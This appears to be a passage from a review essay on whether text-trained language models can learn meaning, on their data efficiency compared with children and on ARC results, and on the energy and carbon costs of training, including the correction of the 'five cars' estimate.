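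They are wrong to say that Bender and Koller assume that reference, the link between a word and a thing, is the key to meaning. Bender and Koller defined meaning by what speakers intend, and allowed for intents about abstract things, so "justice" is not a counterexample. The comparison with gravity is a stronger objection, because it attacks the third step of the argument. Bender and Koller describe conversation as a projection of people's intents into words, and the question is how well someone can recover those intents from the words.

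In another reply, *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) accept that reference matters but deny that a speaker needs any contact with the thing referred to. They describe ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail is not about anyone. Luke, a student, texts the same sentence after reading it in a short article, his only source of information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence is false, since Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete. But Luke has said something false about Peano, so the name he used refers to Peano, even though his only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

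Philosophers such as Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained such cases by a word's history. Luke's use of "Peano" goes back through other people's uses to Peano himself. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech. The words in a language model's training text have this kind of history too. If the model counts as a member of the community that uses the word, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, regardless of what information the model has about him. Mandelkern and Linzen find this plausible but do not claim to have settled it.

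They also point out that Bender and Koller were asking a different question, which was whether a model has learned what its words refer to, rather than whether the words refer at all. Luke can refer to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him. The octopus might refer to coconuts in the same way, which would make its messages meaningful but would not help A build a catapult.

### What text-trained models represent internally

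If text carries enough information about the world, researchers should be able to find some of it inside a model trained on text. They look for it with a probe, a small separate program trained to read a fact from the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Probes need careful controls because they can learn the fact from their own training examples rather than reading it from the model.

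Text carries some of the structure of colour vision, much of it in simple patterns of which words occur near each other. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They used an earlier study in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples. This gave each of 18 common colour words a position in a space where distance reflects how different two colours look. They compared these distances with the distances between the same words inside BERT and two similar models. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, BERT's best layer scored 0.26 when the words appeared in sentences, a weak match that disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Simple counts of which words occur near each colour word scored 0.17.

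Piantadosi and Hill cite a result that is closer to Michael's story about lavender. Patel and Pavlick (2021) found that language models given only a few examples connecting words to a real domain could match the rest of their structure to that domain.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the Llama-2 models, which Meta had trained on two trillion tokens of text, encode where places are. They fed in the names of 39,585 places and trained a probe to read latitude and longitude. On places it had not trained on, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in position with the 70-billion-parameter model and 88% with the 7-billion one. For places within New York City, it accounted for 36% and 22%. Another probe, for the years in which historical figures had died, accounted for 84% of the variation with the largest model.

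The model might have represented only which country each place was in, and the probe might have learned where the countries are. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted position was nearer the true location, so a perfect score is 0 and guessing gives 0.5. The average score worsened from 0.07 to 0.16 but was still much better than guessing. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but not the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, and do not claim that a map amounts to a full model of how the world works.

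In the clearest experiment, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million games of Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a grid and flip their opponent's. Each game was only a list of random legal moves, such as "C5". Nobody told the model the rules, or that a board existed. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorisation could not explain this, because a model trained without any games that opened at C5, about a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

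Li and colleagues then trained a probe to read from the model's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time on the best layer, compared with 26.2% on the same layer of an untrained network. They then altered those numbers until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, so it was using this information to choose moves.

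At first only a fairly complex probe could read the board, which left some doubt about how much of the result came from the probe itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found that a simple linear probe could also read it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2, and reported accuracy of up to 99% in recovering the board without labelled examples.

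These results refute the view that a system trained to predict symbols can learn only which symbols go together. The model recovered a hidden state that had produced the sequence, the kind of inference Bender and Koller had called hopeless for the octopus. But it did not learn that the state was a wooden board with discs on it, because any other system with the same structure would have fitted the data equally well.

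Othello records also carry much more information about the game than ordinary text carries about the world. Every move is legal, and the list of moves determines the board. Code is similar, because a program's text usually determines what it will do. English describes only a small part of any situation, and its writers can lie, joke or be wrong. An octopus listening to two islanders would therefore find it much harder to work out what they mean than to work out the state of an Othello board from the moves.

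There is also some evidence from ordinary sentences. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In theory, a model could learn entailment from which sentences people write together, because people avoid repeating what they have already implied. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* and could detect entailment from models' probabilities well above chance, across many models and datasets, so the models had picked up something about meaning. But the test worked in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted, because people repeat themselves more than the theory assumed.

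### Images, human ratings and actions

Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only to predict text, and said that other kinds of data could teach meaning to the extent that those data reflect what people intend. By 2026 developers were also training the leading models on images, on people's ratings of their answers, and on the results of actions such as running a program. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect these models to fail, and their successes do not refute it. The best evidence about whether text alone can teach meaning comes from older or smaller models, such as GPT-3, Llama-2 and the Othello network.

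Captioned pictures would let the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment recognise a coconut. Running programs gives a model the inputs and outputs that their Java example left out. Ratings show which of several answers a person preferred, which is some evidence of what that person wanted. Bender and Koller had themselves suggested learning from conversations labelled as successful or unsuccessful.

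Chalmers's contribution to a debate, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), presented Bender and Koller's point as being about a lack of sensory grounding. A camera should help a great deal if sensory input is what models lack. But Bender and Koller's definition of meaning implies that the missing element is other people's intentions, and a camera helps with that only indirectly. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient to connect a model's internal states to the world. They think training on human ratings can make that connection because it ties those states to how things really are, but they add that this would not show that a model understands anything.

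Most of what a model learns still comes from pretraining on general text, so the limits of what text can teach matter in practice. The experiments suggest that text can teach a great deal of structure, and that a small amount of other data may be enough to connect much of that structure to the world. Whether the result counts as "understanding" depends partly on the definition, so experiments cannot settle it. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, concluded that scepticism about future models might be premature, since nobody had a definitive reason to think they could or could not understand.

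Researchers still disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, presents the sceptical case alongside the replies about conceptual roles and the history of words. It adds a third reply, from Ellie Pavlick, that researchers should settle the question by studying the models' internals rather than by thought experiment alone. Its evidence for what researchers believe is a 2022 poll of language-processing researchers, in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

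## The amount of text needed compared with a child

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet nearly every child learns to talk from what a few people nearby say. Critics concluded that a method needing so much data must be missing something that people have. They were criticizing its sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data.

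The objection includes a scientific claim, that language models learn unlike children and so are poor guides to how people acquire language. It also includes a practical claim, that models will need more text than exists, as van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen forecast in 2019 for some points of grammar, so progress will stall. The practical claim doesn't follow from the scientific one, because models could learn quite unlike children and still keep improving.

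### Words in a childhood and words in GPT-3's training

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 212 billion words. This estimate assumes about 0.71 words per token, the ratio Kaplan and colleagues got when they split 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens with the same method.

Figures for children are rougher. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, cites recordings from the home of an MIT professor whose child heard or spoke about eight million words between the ages of 9 and 24 months. At that rate, a child would reach 77 million words by age 12. Linzen also cites an estimate of about three million words a year for children in poorer Western families, and puts the total before adulthood at under 100 million.

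| Assumption about the child | Words | GPT-3's text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Linzen's upper limit, birth to adulthood | 100 million | 2,100 |
| The professor's child, continued to age 12 | 77 million | 2,800 |
| Poorer Western families, to age 12 | 36 million | 5,900 |
| One-fifteenth of the professor's child's rate, to age 12 | 5 million | 41,000 |

The last row comes from a study of the Tsimane of Bolivia, who spend about a fifteenth as much of each hour talking to their children as highly educated American families do. This row is the least reliable because it leaves out conversations the children overhear. The other rows extend measurements of small children to age 12, so they don't count what older children read. Reading for an hour a day from age seven, at 150 words a minute, would add about 16 million words and lower the ratio for the professor's child from 2,800 to about 2,300.

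Adjusting the figure for GPT-3 also makes little difference. OpenAI repeated some sources during training, including Wikipedia, which the model went through 3.4 times. Counting only the distinct text, roughly 240 billion tokens, lowers every ratio by about a fifth. A more serious problem is that GPT-3 and the child learned different things. GPT-3's text covered several languages and many specialist subjects that 12-year-olds don't know, so the ratio overstates how much text a model would need just to hold a conversation in English. Even so, none of these corrections brings the ratio close to one, and at the rate the professor's child heard words, hearing 212 billion would take about 33,000 years.

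### Sight, conversation and evolution

One reply is that children learn from much more than words. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 190 million seconds by the age of 12. To make up the difference, what the child sees, touches and does would have to be worth about 1,100 words of text per second. The eyes take in far more raw data than that, but nobody knows how much of it helps with language. Sight cannot account for most of the gap, because children born blind also learn to talk.

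Linzen thought it unclear whether "any plausible amount of non-linguistic input" could make up for the difference. He wanted researchers to test the idea by training models on images as well as text and measuring how much less text they needed. This is a better response than declaring the comparison meaningless, because experiments can estimate how much sight helps a language learner.

Conversation may make each word more useful to a child. A parent usually talks about whatever the child is looking at and answers when the child speaks, whereas GPT-3's training text was not adjusted to what the model had already learned. The studies that Bender and Koller cited, in which children learned little from television, suggest that this interaction matters. If so, word count is the wrong measure for the comparison, but this also partly supports the critics' point, since GPT-3's training involved nothing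 like a conversation.

Evolution's contribution is harder to quantify. A child's brain starts with structure shaped by natural selection, while GPT-3's parameters started out random. If that structure counts as training, the fair comparison is between GPT-3's training and a childhood plus the whole history of the species. The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes, equivalent to about 130 million words of English. Even if all of it were about language, adding it to the 77 million words for the professor's child would lower the ratio only to about 1,000.

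That calculation probably understates what evolution contributes, because a short instruction can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. For example, a learner that assumes sentences have a tree structure can ignore a huge number of other possible grammars. That assumption takes little space to write down, but evolution may have needed millions of lives to find it. Still, nobody inherits a vocabulary, so the genome can only help a child learn words faster.

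### Linzen's case against unlimited pretraining

Linzen, one of the researchers behind the HANS test of word overlap, mainly criticised how the field scored models. On leaderboards such as SuperGLUE, researchers could pretrain a model on as much text as they liked, then fine-tune it on examples drawn from the same source as the test. The score did not account for how much text the model had used.

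The amount of training text was growing quickly. BERT trained on 3.3 billion words in October 2018, and a year later Google's T5 trained on about 130 billion. T5 scored 88.9% on the SuperGLUE benchmark, just below the 89.8% that untrained people scored and more than 20 points above BERT's score from a few months earlier. But the two models had similar designs and training, and differed mainly in scale. Linzen argued that such a leaderboard doesn't separate the quality of a design from the size of the budget behind it. A design that learned well from tens of millions of words would score below T5, and few people would notice it.

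He proposed a second leaderboard alongside the existing ones, with these rules:

- Every model would pretrain on the same text, with separate rankings for smaller and smaller portions of it, including some under 100 million words.
- Researchers would train and test each design separately in several languages, since children can learn any of them.
- Experts would write the test questions to show how a competent speaker ought to behave, and nobody could fine-tune on them.
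- Models that needed only a few examples of a new task would have an advantage.

Linzen accepted that leaderboards without a limit on training data were useful to engineers choosing a model for a product. But he wrote that, "for all we know", the top-ranked designs might work well only with far more data than people get. This was a reasonable worry in May 2020, since papers on large models rarely showed how the models performed when trained on less text. It still needed to be tested, because a design that does best with huge amounts of data might also do best with little.

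### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, a researcher at Google, made a more general argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), aimed at systems that play board games and video games as much as at language models. He wrote that developers can make a system skilled at a task either by building in their own knowledge, as IBM did with its chess computer Deep Blue, or by supplying unlimited training data. Skill gained in either way does not show that the system could learn anything else.

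François Chollet's example is a program that stores situations with the right action for each and, in a new situation, repeats the action stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, this program could master any video game. More data would improve its play but not its ability to handle anything unfamiliar. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same of a machine that acquired the skill by other means.

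Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of three things. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, experience is the data it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the training examples. Without the weights and averages of the full definition, a system's credit for learning one task is roughly

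$$\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

If the simplest program that fits the training examples would also pass the test, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the system earns no credit, however high its score. If two systems start with similar knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

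By this definition, GPT-3's 212 billion words count heavily against it. But Chollet's rules do not allow a direct comparison with a child. He recommended comparing two systems only on tasks that both can learn, at the same level of skill, and with similar priors. GPT-3 and a 12-year-old meet none of these conditions. He also denied that his definition was the only correct one, and agreed that skill is the right thing to measure when someone only wants the task done. For someone who just needs a translation, for example, the amount of training data doesn't matter.

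To measure intelligence in his sense, Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. In another, the answer is the shape that appears most often. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has three attempts to draw the result exactly, including its height and width.

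The ARC puzzles use no words and require no school knowledge, only ideas that some developmental psychologists think infants are born with, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers could not prepare for them. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle, but Chollet knew of no machine-learning method that could make any progress on them. He thought a system that matched people on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this "highly speculative" and warned that someone might find a way to solve the puzzles without intelligence.

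### Larger models and few-shot prompting

Research in 2020 suggested that scaling might improve sample efficiency. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between about a thousand and a billion parameters, and found that the larger ones reached any given loss after fewer tokens. A model with eight times as many parameters needed only about five times as much text to make full use of its size, so critics could no longer assume that the need for text grew in proportion to the size of the model. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that making the best use of ten times as much compute would take less than twice as much text.

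The gain was too small to close the gap with children. The power law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to dataset size implies that even a very large model would have a loss of about 3.5 if trained on 77 million words, compared with about 2.1 on their full 16 billion words. A loss of 3.5 is equivalent to choosing between 32 equally likely tokens at each step, and a loss of 2.1 to choosing between eight.

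The calculation about compute did not hold up either. A later DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla, recommended increasing text and parameters together, at about 20 tokens per parameter (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025, *Pre-training under infinite compute*). For a model the size of GPT-3, that would be 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly 12 times what OpenAI used.

GPT-3 could also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 76.2% with no examples, partly because nothing in the prompt showed that the passage should end after one word. With several examples that showed a single missing word, it scored 86.4%. The same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20%, so the ability to benefit from examples had come with size.

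The argument about data often confused these two kinds of efficiency:

| Kind of efficiency | What counts as data | GPT-3 | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pretraining | All the text that comes before any particular task | About 212 billion words | Under 100 million words by adulthood |
| On a new task | Instructions and examples for that task | Typically 10 to 100 examples | Often one instruction or a couple of examples |

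Linzen had also complained that models need extensive training for each new task. GPT-3 went a long way towards answering this complaint, but did so by using even more pretraining text than T5. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* acknowledges this, citing Linzen, and lists poor sample efficiency in pretraining among GPT-3's limitations. The paper suggests that images, physical interaction or better algorithms might help.

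Supporters could answer that pretraining happens once and benefits every later task, much as an adult who learns a card game in five minutes draws on decades of experience. This comparison works only if GPT-3 really learned new tasks from its prompts, and OpenAI's researchers were not sure that it did. They thought it probably learned to unscramble words from the examples in the prompt, but that it must have learned to translate during pretraining, so examples of translation only helped it identify which skill to use.

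### What models learn from 100 million words

Researchers have since set up something close to Linzen's leaderboard. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023 and has Linzen as one of its organisers, participants train the best model they can on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a harder version. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the challenge has a scientific purpose as well as the engineering aim of making pretraining cheaper. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), Gul, Cotterell and colleagues announced a fourth round that adds Dutch and Chinese, as Linzen had wanted.

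The results do not support his suspicion that transformers, the family of designs that includes BERT, T5 and GPT-3, might need enormous amounts of data to work well. The organisers of the 2024 round reported that the winning entry combined GPT-style and BERT-style training, and that entries using more compute generally did better even though the amount of text was fixed.

BabyLM has also tested whether images and conversation can make up for having less text. In 2024 the organisers offered a track with captioned images, and no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. Captioned images are a poor substitute for a child's experience of living with other people. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make a small model communicative. These results show only that nobody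 has yet found a good way to use images or dialogue in small models.

The text a BabyLM learns from is also quite different from a child's input. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which collects training text in many languages, notes that only 39% of the first BabyLM challenge's data was the kind of language children encounter. Much of the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. A model that learns some grammar from this text is evidence that 100 million words can be enough to learn it, but not that children learn it the same way.

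Meanwhile, the leading models have moved further from the amount of language a person hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* reports that they are usually trained on trillions of words. Each trillion is about 13,000 times what the professor's child would have heard by age 12. The scientific claim has therefore held up well.

### ARC scores up to late 2026

Language models did poorly on Chollet's puzzles for several years, but no longer do. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. Models from Google and Anthropic did nearly as well.

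ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, comes closer to Chollet's definition because it measures how efficiently a system learns. Its small games have no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A system gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as that human baseline.

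The best verified score for a leading model on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the lead. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the testing software. Once the software let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. This result came within weeks of the July score and showed that the score was not proof that such models cannot learn new rules.

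The set-up still affected scores in the next generation of models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100%, also with a special set-up. Systems that run offline have improved quickly too. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the winner a year earlier.

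These scores are strong evidence that current models can learn an unfamiliar rule from very little experience of it. On Chollet's own test, the old complaint about new tasks no longer applies. But ARC scores leave out everything the system knew before the test, which Chollet's definition includes in its denominator. For these models, that knowledge comes from trillions of words and whatever puzzles their developers chose to train them on. The scores also leave out the years of experience that human players bring.

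Accuracy also does not measure how much computation a system used. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, compared systems' costs and found that those with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned the rule well enough to apply it in closely related tasks.

### When the public text runs out

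In 2020 there was plenty of text left to train on. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, a thousand times what GPT-3 trained on. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the estimate, gives a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate already allows for developers using the same text more than once.

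Villalobos and colleagues expected models to use up the whole stock of text sometime between 2026 and 2032 if the trends of the time continued. This could happen sooner if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of text, which makes them cheaper to run. Their 2022 forecast had high-quality text running out in 2026. Fortune (2024) reports that the researchers moved the forecast to a later date partly because developers had learned to make better use of their data.

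The practical claim therefore rests on a real limit. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining quadruples. At those rates, text would grow by about 16% over five years and compute about a thousandfold. But the limit did not stop progress in the six years after GPT-3, and the ARC results show models still improving quickly in late 2026.

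The simplest way to get more from limited text is to reuse it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier work in which training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but the benefit fell quickly after that. A model can also paraphrase the text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) studies both methods and gives formulas for how much they lower the loss when new text is scarce.

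Kim and colleagues asked how far unlimited compute could go. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, or roughly 140 million words, which is closer to a human quantity than to GPT-3's. With the usual training method, too many repetitions or too many parameters eventually made the loss rise, because the models were fitting accidents of that particular text. Kim and colleagues then made two changes:

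1. They strengthened weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling parameters towards zero and so discourages a model from memorising. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With it, larger models kept getting better, and the trend pointed to a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.
2. They trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size, possibly because each had picked up different patterns.

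Kim and colleagues estimate that, with unlimited compute, combining these methods would match the usual approach's best loss with 5.17 times less text. They also trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, which kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so the final model need not take much compute to run. Their estimate extrapolates from tests on small models to infinitely many, infinitely large ones. In a separate experiment with an existing model, though, averaging several models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text beat ordinary training on 73 billion.

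Others soon did better with even less text. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes a group of models, totaling 18 billion parameters, that trained on 100 million tokens and matched an ordinary model trained on a billion. A hundred million tokens is about 71 million words, close to what the professor's child would have heard by age 12. The tenfold gain is large by engineering standards, but the ordinary model was trained on only about a fifth as much text as BERT had in 2018.

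## The cost of training in money, energy and access

Methods that get more out of limited text mostly do so by using more computation, which costs money. In June 2019, four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) gave some of the first estimates of the money and energy involved. The three researchers, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argued that progress in natural language processing (NLP) had come to depend on spending a lot of both, and that researchers outside industry could no longer keep up. They did not ask whether larger models would reason better.

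### What training cost in 2019

Strubell and colleagues ran several published models for up to a day each on their own graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips most researchers use for training. They measured the average power and combined it with the training time that each model's developers had reported:

$$E=\frac{1.58\,t\,(p_c+p_r+g\,p_g)}{1000}$$

Here *E* is the energy in kilowatt-hours and *t* is the time in hours. The main processors draw *p_c* watts, the memory draws *p_r*, and each of the *g* GPUs draws *p_g*. The factor of 1.58, the global average for data centres in 2018, means that for every 100 watts the computers use, the building uses another 58, mainly for cooling. American electricity produced an average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so multiplying *E* by 0.954 gives the emissions in pounds.

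Training the smaller BERT on 64 GPUs could take 79.2 hours and draw 12,041.51 watts in all. The computers would use about 954 kilowatt-hours, or 1,507 with the overhead, and generating that electricity would emit 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide. Strubell and colleagues put one passenger's flight between New York and San Francisco at 1,984 pounds.

| Model | Hardware | Hours | Energy (kWh) | CO₂ (pounds) | Cost of renting the hardware |
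|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, small | 8 GPUs | 12 | 27 | 26 | $41–$140 |
| Transformer, big | 8 GPUs | 84 | 201 | 192 | $289–$981 |
| ELMo | 3 GPUs | 336 | 275 | 262 | $433–$1,472 |
| BERT, smaller version | 64 GPUs | 79 | 1,507 | 1,438 | $3,751–$12,571 |
| BERT, smaller version | 16 TPUs | 96 | – | – | $2,074–$6,912 |
| GPT-2 | 32 TPUs | 168 | – | – | $12,902–$43,008 |
| Architecture search | 8 GPUs | 274,120 | 656,347 | 626,155 | $942,973–$3,201,722 |
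| Architecture search | 1 TPU | 32,623 | – | – | $44,055–$146,848 |

GPT-2 was trained for a week on 32 TPUs, Google's own chips for machine learning. That is 5,376 chip-hours, at between $2.40 and $8 each. The lower price is for computer time that the cloud company may interrupt. Strubell and colleagues left the chips' energy use blank because Google had published too little about how much power TPUs draw.

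A company could easily afford $43,000 for a single training run, but developing a model takes many runs. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs from their own work on LISA, a model that analyses the grammar of sentences and won an award at a 2018 conference. Over 172 days they ran 4,789 training jobs, which kept about 60 GPUs busy throughout. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours and cost $52 to $175. The whole project took 239,942 GPU-hours and would have cost $103,000 to $350,000 to rent, about 2,000 times as much as training the model once. The electricity alone would have cost $9,870.

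### The "five cars" figure

The largest number in the table, 626,155 pounds, became the most famous. It is an estimate for an architecture search, in which software tries thousands of variants of a model's design and keeps the ones that work best. David So and colleagues at Google had used such a search to find the Evolved Transformer, an improved design for translation, and reported that the search took 979 million training steps. The big Transformer needs 84 hours on eight GPUs for 300,000 steps, so Strubell and colleagues calculated that 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours. They put a car's lifetime emissions, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds, about a fifth of their estimate for the search. They also noted that the search had improved the best translation score by only 0.1 points.

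The figure was for the emissions from designing a model, which happens once, but many people took it for the emissions from training one. A summary table on the paper's first page made this mistake easy by listing the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)". *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, traces how the figure spread. One of the 2019 authors posted the table on Twitter, and MIT Technology Review and Forbes picked it up. In a sample of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use, collected in April 2025, 9% still repeated the claim that training a language model emits as much as five cars.

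CleanTechnica's *No, Machine Learning Does Not Have A Huge Carbon Debt* (2019) objected that people train a model occasionally and use it many times, and called for a new calculation with better assumptions.

### Google's correction and Strubell's reply

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, used Google's records to recalculate the emissions from the search, which had run on 200 TPUs for 6.8 days. Patterson (2022), in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, gives the figure as 3,223 kilograms, so the published estimate of 284,019 kilograms was 88 times too high.

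Most of the error came from assuming that every model in the search was trained at full size. The search by So and colleagues had tested variants on a small stand-in for the real task, and only the best ones were trained at full size. The stand-in used the small Transformer, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and processed an eighth as much text per step. Strubell and colleagues therefore overestimated the computation by a factor of 18.7.

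The remaining factor of almost five came from the equipment. Google's TPUs did about 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as the GPUs in the estimate, and the energy overhead factor at its Georgia data centre was 1.10 instead of 1.58. Cleaner electricity did not contribute, because Georgia's was about as carbon-intensive as the American average.

The error was visible in the original table, which has two rows for the search. One lists 32,623 hours on one TPU, almost exactly the total that Google later reported. The other lists 274,120 hours on eight GPUs, or 2.2 million GPU-hours, 67 times as many. Google measured a TPU of that type as only 4.3 times as fast as one of those GPUs at running the big Transformer, so the two rows could not both describe the same search.

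Seven of the paper's nine authors, including the designers of the search, listed Google as an employer. They had access to the real figures, but also an interest in making Google's emissions look small. The correction is still convincing, because they published each step of the arithmetic and Strubell, in a thread on Twitter, called their estimates "technically more correct". Strubell replied that the 2019 estimate was reasonable given what was public, and that Google's figures were better mainly because they drew on proprietary information. That is a good defence of the assumptions about chips and data centres, but a weaker one of the larger error, because So and colleagues' paper did describe the smaller task. The Google researchers conceded, however, that the details were scattered across several subsections.

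Strubell also complained that senior researchers at Google kept returning to one old estimate when much larger models were coming into use. The Google paper supports this complaint. It includes figures for five large language models, added at Strubell's suggestion, and uses measurements from OpenAI for GPT-3, the best-known model of 2020. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted an estimated 552 tonnes, equivalent to nearly ten cars. The earlier estimate of five cars per model was therefore too low for GPT-3, although it had been far too high for the models of 2019.

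### Energy use after GPT-3

In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Google researchers Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) calculated that better model designs, chips and data centres had cut the energy needed to train a model of the original Transformer's quality 83-fold in four years. Machine learning's share of Google's energy use had also stayed at 10–15% from 2019 to 2021. The researchers predicted that total emissions from training would level off and be falling by 2030 if the whole field adopted the same practices.

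Strubell disputed this in *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*, a podcast episode by Bender and Hanna (2023). When something gets cheaper, people often do so much more of it that the total rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Efficiency alone is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to the total.

So far the largest training runs have followed Strubell's prediction. Luccioni and colleagues cite company reports of emissions of 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma family of models and 11,390 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3 family. The Llama 3 figure equals the lifetime emissions of about 200 cars. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours, about 240 times as much as GPT-3. The opposing forecast covers all training worldwide and runs to 2030, so these cases do not refute it. But developers have clearly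 used the gains in efficiency to train much bigger models.

Data centres have grown too. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At full power, it would use as much energy in under 80 minutes as was used to train GPT-3. In a year it would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, more than half of what Google used in 2020. Much of this energy goes to answering users rather than training models. According to Google's figures for 2019 to 2021, running finished models already took three-fifths of the energy it used for machine learning. The 2019 estimates had left out the energy for running models.

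*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues wrote in 2020 and published in March 2021, considered who bears these costs. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without any reference to meaning. Their section on the environment relied on Strubell's estimates. Bender said in the podcast that its only real addition was a reminder to consider environmental racism, meaning that pollution and climate change fall hardest on people who are already marginalised. People in the Maldives, for example, face rising seas but get little from a model built for English speakers.

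Bender and her colleagues also argued that renewable power does not remove the environmental cost of training, because a data centre that uses it leaves less for others. Patterson and colleagues called this a fallacy in their 2021 paper, because Google's contracts pay for new wind and solar farms. Their rebuttal holds only where clean generation grows as fast as demand from data centres.

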